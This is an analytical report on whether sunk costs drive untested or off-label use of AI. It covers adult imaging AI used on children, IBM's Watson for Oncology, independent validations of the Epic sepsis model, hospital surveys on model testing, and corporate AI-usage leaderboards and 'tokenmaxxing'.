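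The argument for off-label use of drugs in children also applies to AI, because few AI systems are labelled for children. *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis* cites an analysis of 876 AI devices with FDA authorisation, only 17% of which were labelled for use in children. Even devices with that label may not have been tested on children. Laborie and colleagues report that of 149 AI devices labelled for children in 2024, makers had validated 28 on data that included children and 22 on adults alone, and there was no information for the other 99.

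Whitney and colleagues argue against banning off-label imaging AI because patients would lose some benefits. They prefer that developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients share responsibility for preventing harm, rather than look for someone to blame afterwards. This is sensible, but shared responsibility can leave nobody with the authority to refuse a new use. If a hospital's managers want more use from a system they have paid for, somebody who isn't accountable for its cost should be able to say no.

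Davis is more worried that doctors may be unable to judge whether a system will work outside its label, because their training doesn't cover machine learning. She notes that the FDA's main documents on medical AI from 2019, 2021 and 2023 did not discuss off-label use. She proposes a separate approval process for AI devices, in which makers would have to consider foreseeable off-label uses and describe their risks in the user manual. This would give doctors some warning, but listing those uses could also promote them.

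Some users may not know that they are using a product off-label. *How AI should be used in radiology* found that a significant number of commercial products had incomplete or ambiguous statements of intended use. The wording of these statements also affects a maker's legal duties.

### How often clinicians use AI outside its label

Reliable figures for off-label AI use are hard to find. On its *Pediatric Radiology AI Resources* page, the American College of Radiology asks members which adult tools they are using on children and how well they work. The question suggests that radiologists are familiar with the practice, but it doesn't show how common it is. Drug researchers can compare a prescription with a diagnosis. To do the same for AI, hospitals would have to record each patient's age and the purpose of each scan alongside the system's output, then compare them with the label.

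Surveys show that many clinicians use AI, but not how much of that use is off-label. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reports that 81% of doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association use AI at work, most commonly to summarise medical research and standards of care. Wyanoke Group's *New Study Finds AI Adoption Accelerating Among Health Care Providers* (2026) describes a survey of more than 600 American health professionals, in which 48% of AI users used it to support clinical decisions. Of those whose organizations supported the use of AI, only 16% said there were clear and comprehensive policies.

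Some of this use probably involves general-purpose language models, which have no medical label, so a doctor who asks one about a patient's treatment is not, strictly speaking, using it off-label. She also has no official statement of which patients and tasks it has been tested on. The model may well give a good answer, but she has to judge each one herself. Language models can summarise so much literature that the result becomes difficult to check, as epocrates points out.

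Sunk cost is unlikely to explain much of this use, since many of these models are free or cheap. It could matter more where a hospital has bought an expensive licence for all its staff. The surveys don't record who paid, so they can't show whether doctors at such hospitals use the models for riskier tasks.

### Why untested uses of software can spread quickly

Doctors prescribe drugs off-label one patient at a time, whereas a single decision may extend an imaging system's use to thousands of patients. In comments to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (2025) describes how hospitals use examination codes to match scans to AI models. If an administrator adds the code for children's chest X-rays to the list for an adult system, the system will analyse every such X-ray from then on. Under a flat licence, this costs the hospital almost nothing and lowers the average cost per scan.

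A system can also end up being used on a new population without anyone deciding to expand its use. The College notes that a hospital's mix of patients may change when it opens a clinic or acquires another hospital, even though the system's settings stay the same.

Harm from medical AI can be difficult to notice. A drug may cause a rash or a bleed that the patient reports, and regulators keep databases of suspected side effects, including those from off-label use. If an AI system misses a tumour, the scan looks normal, and by the time the patient falls ill nobody may connect the two events. A drug that doesn't work can also go unnoticed, because a patient whose bipolar disorder fails to improve on gabapentin seems to have an illness that is hard to treat.

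The usual way to check an imaging system is to compare its output with the radiologist's final report. If the radiologist has come to rely on the system, the two may agree even when both are wrong. This check doesn't work for a risk score, such as the one the Epic sepsis model gives hospital patients, because no one can confirm the score by looking at an image. The College says that following patients over time may be the only way to confirm such scores.

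Averages can hide the problem too. Suppose a system finds 90% of abnormalities in adults but only 60% in children, and children account for 3% of the abnormal scans. Its overall detection rate is 89.1%, so a hospital that tracked only that rate would see almost no change after extending the system to children.

Off-label use may also affect patients for whom the system does work. Some systems move urgent scans to the front of the radiologist's queue, so every false alarm in a child makes another patient wait longer. In Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Dr. Sammer, who chairs the College's working group on AI for children, asks how extending such a system to patients as young as six would affect those it doesn't prioritise.

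A hospital can test software on a new population without putting anyone at risk, which it can't do with a drug. The Freiburg researchers used X-rays that doctors had already read and acted on, so no child's treatment depended on the result. Doctors often defend giving children drugs off-label because trials are impractical. That defence is much weaker for an imaging system when the hospital has several hundred children's X-rays on file and a radiologist to check the system's answers.

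## Two hospital AI systems: Watson for Oncology and the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals often start using an AI system without first testing it on their own past records. They widely adopted IBM's Watson for Oncology and the Epic sepsis model before good independent evidence existed for either. Watson recommended cancer treatments, and the Epic model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals used both systems for the purposes their makers sold them for, so neither was used off-label.

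The two systems are useful to compare because their costs differed. One American cancer centre spent $62 million on a project that used Watson, while the sepsis model came with records software that hospitals already had. If hospitals also deployed the sepsis model without testing it, then this can happen without a large investment.

### MD Anderson's $62 million project

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center worked with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a separate project from Watson for Oncology that used the same IBM technology. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), Watson was to analyse the medical records of lung cancer and leukaemia patients. Clinicians would use the results to advise on care and match patients with clinical trials.

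A university audit found that MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million on its IBM Watson project and bypassed the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). MacSurfer reports that Lynda Chin, who ran the project, arranged most of its agreements without competitive bidding. One was with the consultancy PwC, which was supposed to write a business plan for any cancer products the project produced. By February 2017 the university had put the project on hold indefinitely because costs had spiralled.

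MD Anderson stopped its Watson project even though it could recover very little of the $62.1 million it had spent, which counts against a simple sunk-cost explanation. It may still have continued for too long, since the audit covered how the centre spent the money and did not assess whether it should have stopped sooner.

Chin left her post in 2015, which may have made the project easier to stop. In experiments, people who feel responsible for a losing investment are more reluctant to abandon it. But rising costs are a good reason to stop a project regardless of who runs it. The project was also unfinished, so MD Anderson was deciding whether to keep funding it. Its exit is therefore weak evidence of what a hospital does with an expensive system that already works.

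### How IBM trained and sold Watson for Oncology

IBM said that Watson for Oncology could recommend treatments for 13 cancers, that its recommendations drew on data from real patients, and that 230 hospitals worldwide used it, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

Internal IBM documents, which the medical news site STAT obtained in 2018, gave a different account of the training. They blamed IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York for training Watson on a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. A small number of specialists supplied the treatment recommendations in the training material.

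A system trained this way learns to imitate how those specialists would treat imaginary patients. It doesn't learn whether the treatments work. It may also do badly with a real patient whose combination of illnesses, such as a lung tumour and failing kidneys, nobody thought to include.

The documents were slides that the deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division presented in the summer of 2017. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* quotes STAT's report that IBM's own medical specialists and its customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" while the company was promoting the product worldwide. IBM had no reason to exaggerate these faults, so the slides are fairly credible evidence that the advice was sometimes dangerous. They don't establish that any patient was harmed,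 because an oncologist still had to choose the treatment.

Other evidence at the time looked better. According to Cancer Health, studies at the 2017 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology astounded cancer researchers with Watson's ability to create effective treatment plans. Researchers often judged Watson by how frequently it agreed with a hospital's own specialists, which is a weak test. If Watson agrees with the doctors in 90 cases out of 100, it has added nothing in those 90, and the study can't show who was right in the other ten. Agreement is even harder to interpret outside the United States, where a hospital may not be able to get a drug that New York specialists prefer, or its patients' insurance may not cover it. Its doctors could then disagree with Watson for good reasons. Only a study that followed patients could have shown whether they did better with Watson's advice.

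IBM's investment should be considered separately from the hospitals' investments. IBM kept selling Watson for Oncology after its own staff had listed serious faults in it. That looks like escalation of commitment, but the ordinary profit motive would also explain it. Once IBM had built the software, supplying it to another hospital presumably cost little and brought in more revenue. Warner-Lambert was in much the same position with Neurontin.

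Each hospital, by contrast, decided to adopt Watson before spending anything on it, so its own sunk costs can't explain that decision. Those costs could only have affected later decisions, such as whether to keep using Watson after doctors noticed bad advice, or whether to extend it from breast cancer to cancers for which nobody at the hospital had checked its advice. The number of hospitals that signed up is evidence about IBM's salesmanship and demand for AI, not about sunk-cost pressure.

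### How the Epic sepsis model produced a score

Epic Systems makes electronic health record software. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A hospital might need a licence and some staff time to set up the alerts, but it didn't have to buy and connect a separate system.

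The first version was a penalised logistic regression. It multiplied facts from the patient's record, including age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication, by fixed weights, then added the results and converted the total into a risk between 0 and 1. "Penalised" means that the fitting procedure kept each weight small unless the data strongly supported a larger one. The model updated each patient's score, on a scale from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes and alerted staff if it passed a threshold the hospital had chosen.

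Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The way Epic identified sepsis among these patients was a problem. It relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. So if a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed an antibiotic, the prescription could raise the patient's score, and the model would seem to have detected sepsis when it had partly detected the doctor's suspicion.

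### What independent tests found

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic sepsis model in 2021. They studied 38,455 hospitalizations at their own medical centre in 2018 and 2019, using a definition of sepsis closer to the one Medicare uses. They excluded scores that came after a clinician had already acted, because a warning is too late to help by then.

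The Michigan researchers' main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the study's other results. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases and did not flag 83% of patients without sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of hospitalizations, so for every 1,000 hospitalizations, the model would have flagged about 22 of the 66 with sepsis and wrongly flagged about 159 of the 934 without it.

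| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| Patients without sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| All patients | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The model flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case, and would still have received no warning for two-thirds of sepsis cases.

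Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and when it begins. The definition matters, because another study, which identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, got an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. But hospitals bought the model for early warning, and the Michigan definition is better for that purpose.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) reports that the Epic sepsis model was no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests.

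Performance also varied from one hospital to the next. Across the three studies that Patel and colleagues pooled, the average AUROC was 0.65, but at nine hospitals in a single study it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on another hospital's results without validating the model locally.

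### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines the results of many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own data. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

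To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to set the Epic model's alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria before they had a blood count, and the researchers excluded them. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it warns of about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

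Clinicians at these four systems were already seeing the alerts, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt a clinician to order both. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to the new version, which is some evidence against this effect.

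Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by testing the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of Boston-area hospitals, before the group considered using it. For almost six months, they ran the model without showing clinicians the results. It scored 198,494 encounters, with an AUROC of 0.89 on the sepsis definition it was trained to predict, and 0.85 and 0.94 on two others. About 68% of these encounters were with emergency patients who went home, who are fairly easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Among emergency patients admitted to the hospitals, the AUROC was only 0.75.

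The results look worse when researchers judge each warning separately. A patient who stays for four days gets about 384 scores, but most studies consider only the highest. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on 31,951 hospitalizations at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. The model's AUROC was 0.86 when judged by patient but 0.62 when judged hour by hour, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24.

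Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it goes off, to spare their staff repeated alerts. When the Tufts researchers simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced useful later alerts. They used the version without local tuning, which may explain part of the poor result. At the four health systems that had tuned the model, the AUROC for individual predictions over the next four hours was 0.75 to 0.86.

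| Version and place | AUROC by patient | Sepsis cases caught | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Version 1, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Version 2, Epic's own figures | 0.84–0.88 | 60% | 14–20% |
| Version 2, same four health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
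| Version 2 without local tuning, Tufts | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

This time Epic's figures hold up well. The model is a real improvement, though most of the patients it flags still don't have sepsis. It is less clear whether it saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests a benefit from either version. It found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from the first version. But the study only compared patients before and after the change, and staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients.

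### Why hospitals kept the first version

Many hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version of the Epic sepsis model. In May 2025, by Epic's count, 125 health care organizations were using the first version and 78 the second. By August, 95 had the second version, but more than 100 still had the first, four years after the Michigan study.

The first version cost each hospital little, so other explanations for keeping it are more likely than escalation. Moving to the second version takes work, because staff have to match the model's inputs to the hospital's records and train it on local patients. Some hospitals may never have checked the first version's performance, while others may have found it adequate, which is possible given its AUROC of 0.84 at one of the four systems.

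Hospitals also had reasons to want a sepsis alert. International guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, and federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. A hospital under that pressure would probably turn on whatever tool its records software offered.

The one remaining sunk cost is the records software itself, which is among the most expensive things a hospital buys. Managers who have paid for it may want to use every feature, which would be sunk-cost pressure from buying the software, not the AI feature. However, a hospital that ignored its past spending would also turn on a feature that costs almost nothing if it thought the feature worked. Timing might help separate the two explanations. If sunk-cost pressure matters, hospitals would be expected to turn on most of these features in the first year or two after installing the software, including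 features that nobody there has tested.

### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed a national survey by the American Hospital Association, which 2,425 hospitals answered in 2023, according to the University of Minnesota. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, most often to forecast how inpatients would fare. Healthcare Dive reports that among hospitals that used the models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

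Testing has since become more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed two years of data from the same survey. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of users that had tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 45% to 57% for bias. In 2024, 58% monitored all or most of their models after putting them into use.

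The other 29% included about 11% that had tested some or a few of their models for accuracy in 2024, and another 15% where the person who filled in the survey didn't know. Very few hospitals said they had tested none.

However, a "yes" in this survey may not mean much. The survey doesn't show whether a hospital tested a model before or after turning it on, how good the test was, or what the hospital did if the model failed. A test on data from the whole health system also counts as a "yes". The sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in the same network, so a system-wide average could easily have hidden the worst results.

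The newest survey covers hospitals' use of AI but not their testing of it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025. The share using generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes, rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. Because generative AI spread so quickly, hospitals may well have more untested uses now than they did in 2024, even if they test a larger share of their predictive models.

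### Whether richer hospitals test more

In Nong and colleagues' study, local testing was more common at hospitals with high operating margins, meaning those that keep more of their revenue after paying running costs, and at hospitals that belonged to a larger health system. Among hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, 76% of system members had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals.

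Most of the reasons the researchers suggest for skipping tests involve resources. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists cost, a lack of technical skill and no financial incentive. It adds that hospitals may underestimate the harm or think testing isn't required.

Comparing richer and poorer hospitals is a weak way to tell whether heavy investment makes hospitals unwilling to look for faults, because a high margin shows what a hospital can afford, not what it has spent on AI. Whether a hospital built its own models is a better indicator of investment, since building them takes far more staff time than turning on a vendor's. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test than those that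 used models from their records vendor. Hospitals that can build a model usually have people who can test one, and that advantage seems to outweigh any reluctance to find fault with their own work.

The vendor's role is less clear than this comparison implies. Among hospitals using AI models in 2024, 80% of those with the market-leading records software had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of those with other software. Hospitals with the leading software tend to be larger and to belong to health systems, which may explain the difference. A hospital can still test a model from its records vendor, but it can also start using one without having any data scientists.

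Easy access also seems to matter more than money for how many ways hospitals use AI. Richwine and colleagues asked about 16 possible uses. Among hospitals that had adopted AI, those that got some of it from their records vendor reported about 2.5 more uses than those that didn't, after adjustment for other differences. The hospitals with the highest margins reported only 0.3 more than the rest, which could be due to chance. Some of the vendor effect may arise because hospitals that were keen on AI both used it more and got it from every source they could find.

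These surveys include no data on sunk costs because nobody asked what each hospital had paid for its models. It would help to ask that, and whether the hospital had ever turned a model off after a poor test result. If hospitals that paid more for a model were less likely to turn it off after equally poor results, that would be much better evidence of sunk-cost pressure than the number of hospitals using it.

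## Company targets for employee use of AI

In the first half of 2026, managers at several large companies openly pressed employees, mostly software developers, to use the AI that the company had paid for. They set targets for how many employees should use AI, or tracked each person's use on dashboards and leaderboards. The hospital surveys don't show whether hospital managers put similar pressure on their staff.

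Many of these dashboards count tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads or writes. A token is about three quarters of a word, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, can use millions of tokens in an afternoon because it rereads its files and notes as it goes. Using more tokens than a job needs in order to look productive is known as "tokenmaxxing".

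### What the companies counted

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* (2026). It also began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. Employees told the newspaper that colleagues were trying to raise their token counts by automating unnecessary tasks with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents. Amazon had told staff that the counts would not affect performance evaluations, but several believed managers were watching the counts anyway.

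These employees were anonymous, and their accounts don't show how many people inflated their counts. Amazon has confirmed less than they described. A spokesperson told Business Insider that a leaderboard called KiroRank had existed, but described it as an informal tracker that a group of employees had built (*Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’*, 2026). The company said it tracks tokens to measure costs and doesn't encourage tokenmaxxing.

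At Meta, too, an employee built the leaderboard. It tracked usage by more than 85,000 staff and listed the top 250. Meta employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to a report by the news site The Information, relayed by Gergely Orosz (2026) in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. That is about 700 million tokens per employee, far more than anyone could read, so agents must have used nearly all of them. The heaviest user used roughly 280 billion, according to SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting*, or about 400 times the average.

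Orosz calculates that Meta's 60.2 trillion tokens would have cost $900 million at the list prices of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and perhaps $100 million or more with a discount. The higher figure is about $15 per million tokens. That estimate is probably too high for agents, because they read more text than they write and AI providers charge less for text a model reads.

JPMorgan asked its roughly 65,000 engineers and technologists to use AI in their regular work, according to AI News' *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Managers track how often these employees use AI, and internal systems label some of them "light users" and others "heavy users". Their use may also influence performance reviews.

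Business Insider obtained screenshots of Disney's "AI Adoption Dashboard" that covered about 4,800 product and technology employees over nine workdays in April, according to Index.vn's *Disney employees AI usage revealed by internal documents*. The dashboard has milestones and streaks, and one employee used a chatbot 51,000 times a day, as Ace (2026) reports in *One Disney Employee Used AI Chatbot 51,000 Times a Day*. That is an average of about 35 times a minute, so software was presumably sending the requests. Some managers sent check-in messages to engineers who didn't use AI, according to *Disney Wants Tech Staffers to Move Fast With AI Without ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026). A person familiar with Disney's strategy said the dashboard was meant to help staff use AI efficiently, not to reward high usage.

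### How spending leads to needless use

The pressure on employees to use AI seems to begin with its cost. *How Meta and Others Track AI Use, and Why It's Getting Complicated* (2026) reports that rising AI bills have led executives to look for proof that employees are using the tools and that the money was well spent. The Financial Times links the push for employee use at technology companies to their need to show returns on AI infrastructure. Both explanations are the journalists' own, and neither article quotes an executive giving that reason.

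Companies measure employees' AI activity because tokens are easy to count and results are hard to prove. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said it was "very hard to draw a line" between the company's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and more useful features for customers (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). In an article from SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, the analyst Jake Paul distinguishes asking whether a team uses AI at all, a reasonable question about adoption, from judging people by their tokens per quarter. He compares the second to IBM's old practice of judging engineers by the lines of code they wrote, which produced bloated software.

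Employees who know that managers look at the count start to choose tasks that raise it. A Microsoft engineer told Orosz that they asked an AI tool questions the documentation already answered, had it prototype features that would never ship, and gave it work that would have been quicker by hand. The engineer, who was fairly new and worried about job security, wanted only to avoid being seen as someone who "uses too little AI". Executives may then see the inflated count as evidence that staff find the tools useful, which could help justify a bigger budget.

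How much waste a target causes probably depends on what it counts.

| What the company counts or rewards | Example | Easiest way to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of developers who use AI each week | Amazon | One query a week |
| Rank by tokens used | Meta | Agents that run for hours |
| Minimum monthly spending | Salesforce | Throwaway projects, up to the minimum |
| "Light" or "heavy" use | JPMorgan | Enough use to avoid the "light" label |
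| Streaks and milestones | Disney | Regular use, needed or not |
| Cash prizes for new business ideas | KPMG | An idea that the judges like |

A ranking is the worst of these targets because it has no upper limit. Amazon's 80% target could hardly have produced much waste on its own, since a developer could meet it on Monday morning and not use AI again that week. Salesforce's approach falls between the two. An engineer there told Orosz that a desktop widget showed each developer's spending against an expected monthly minimum, recently $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, another coding tool. Some developers met the minimum by asking for software that had nothing to do with their jobs.

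Most of this use was pointless rather than dangerous. A prototype that a developer deletes wastes money but affects no customer. The risk is greater when an agent can act without a person checking each step. MeshClaw can start code deployments and sort email, and several Amazon employees told the Financial Times that they worried about giving it permission to act for them. A mistake by such an agent could do damage even if an employee invented the task to raise a token count.

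### The case for targets

People often won't try a new tool without a push, according to Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson who is nonetheless critical of the leaderboards (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Kapani (2026), in *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?*, gives some support for this, reporting that adoption of Claude Code was 78% but daily use was only 50%. If a tool would help and staff ignore it out of habit, the company loses by leaving it idle, whatever it paid. A usage target alone is therefore not a sign of sunk-cost pressure.

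*Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), written for DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, argues that the costs of leaderboards that rank employees by AI use outweigh the benefits. About 30% of developers in a DORA survey trusted AI output only "a little" or "not at all", and a leaderboard can get such people to experiment. It can also identify heavy users who have found good methods and could teach them to colleagues. One cost is that employees competing for rank may keep their best methods to themselves.

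Shopify, which built what may have been the first token leaderboard in 2025, seems to have got the benefits without much of the waste. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Orosz that he asks the highest spenders what they are working on. If someone's spending spikes within a day, the system cuts off their access until they confirm the spike was deliberate. Shopify has also renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. This is the company's own account of its success, but the safeguards make sense because employees are less likely to invent a project if they know the boss will ask about it.

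Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has defended heavy spending on AI by saying that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of the engineer's salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times as productive as a result. One engineer's results are weak evidence for a policy covering 85,000 people, and this engineer may have been unusually good at deciding when to use AI.

A defender of targets could say that their purpose is to get employees to experiment, which means using AI for tasks on which nobody in the company has tested it. This is a good argument for work that an expert can check and undo. A developer who tries an agent on an unfamiliar coding task, for example, can test the result and discard it. The argument is much weaker when a bank employee uses a language model to assess loan applications, because a bad decision may go unnoticed for years.

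Companies can also encourage employees to use AI without tracking each person's use. Marco Argenti, Goldman Sachs's chief information officer, considers such tracking unhelpful and looks instead at how fast the bank's 12,000 engineers turn an idea into a working product, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Goldman Sachs’ tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn’t useful*.

### What happened when the bills arrived

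Whether sunk costs could explain the targets depends on how a company pays for AI. If it pays a flat $100 a month for each of 1,000 developers, it spends $100,000 a month before anyone opens the tool, and each query costs nothing extra. Managers might push for more use to get the company's money's worth, or simply because more use is free. If the company pays by the token, every task adds to the bill, and the only sunk costs are training, setup and any minimum purchase. A manager trying to recover past spending would then have little reason to reward employees for adding new charges.

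Token pricing is becoming more common. Angelo reports that Anthropic moved from a flat fee to usage-based pricing. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told the Associated Press that token costs at the big businesses her firm advises have been doubling "almost every other month". In her example, a company that spends $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month, which would grow to $32 million within six months at that rate.

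At several companies, the pressure to use AI eased as these bills came in, as would be expected if managers had been pushing it because extra use seemed free or because they didn't know what it cost. Uber had ranked its teams by AI use, and it spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool, as a spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). AT&T restricted some employees' access to a coding assistant, and Meta reportedly began to limit what staff spent on outside AI tools, according to Constantin (2026), *Tokenminimizing*.

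Amazon shut down KiroRank, its internal AI leaderboard, in late May. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that it had been built with "good intentions" but had created extra costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. In October the company told engineers in revised guidance that token use and adoption can be useful signals, but that turning them into targets may add cost or complexity, EconoTimes reports in *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026).

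This retreat is evidence against escalation of commitment. Companies that felt bound by what they had spent would have pushed harder as the total rose, but these cut back within months. Cost may not have been the only reason, though. Meta's leaderboard came down within about two days of The Information's story, so embarrassment probably played a part. Amazon's official announcement said that KiroRank had achieved its goal of getting employees to use AI. Employees who spoke to 404 Media for *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated* suspected that Amazon had really shut it down because of cheating and expense. One admitted to cheating after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

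Uber's overspending may also be weaker evidence about the effect of its leaderboard than it seems. The programmer Simon Willison points out in a 2026 post on *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. The cap is also not very strict, since an employee who uses two tools can still spend $36,000 a year.

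JPMorgan's case is harder to explain by sunk costs. The bank was tracking employees' use of AI by March 2026, yet its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said in July that its token spending in the first half of the year was "a trivial number", according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026). The bank had spent money on AI in other ways, but token bills can't have led it to track its staff. More likely, it expected AI to make them more productive. Barnum forecast that token spending would rise in the second half of the year, and the bank began telling employees not to use the most expensive models for simple jobs such as summarising a report.

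Sunk-cost pressure could still matter where companies pay in advance. Suppose two similar companies each buy 10 billion tokens that expire at the end of the year, but one pays twice as much because it signed just before a price cut. Until the tokens run out, using more of them costs neither company anything extra. If the company that paid more pressed its staff harder to use up its tokens, that would be good evidence of a sunk-cost effect.

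### Buyers that also sell AI

Amazon and Meta are poor test cases for how buyers of AI behave because they also own data centres. Amazon expected to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on AI and data centres, and it sells computing power to other companies. If its own developers use AI constantly, that helps persuade customers that the product is worth buying. Amazon also has a stake in Anthropic, and Roytburg reports that the rise in Anthropic's valuation made up nearly half of Amazon's recent profits. Uber and Disney don't have these reasons to promote AI.

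The large cloud companies have told investors that customers take up new AI chips as fast as the companies can install them. These companies therefore seem unlikely to be encouraging staff to use AI in order to fill idle chips, as a hospital might look for operations to fill a robot's schedule. An agent doing pointless work at Amazon could be using capacity that a customer would have paid for.

Meta may have had a different motive. A long-serving engineer there told Orosz that the leaderboard's real purpose was to generate records of people working with AI, which Meta could use to train its next coding model. This is one employee's guess, but if it is right, tokenmaxxing would have undermined the plan, because records of developers assigning pointless tasks are unlikely to make good training data.

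### How readily companies give up on AI projects

Business surveys cover a different decision, whether to keep funding a project that is going badly. The consultancy Emergn surveyed 700 senior business leaders, and only 30% said their organization considered it normal to shut down an underperforming AI or transformation project, according to CIO Dive. Nearly half said projects usually stop only after consuming significant time and money. Emergn says organizations usually keep these projects going because of sunk costs, office politics and poor information about performance.

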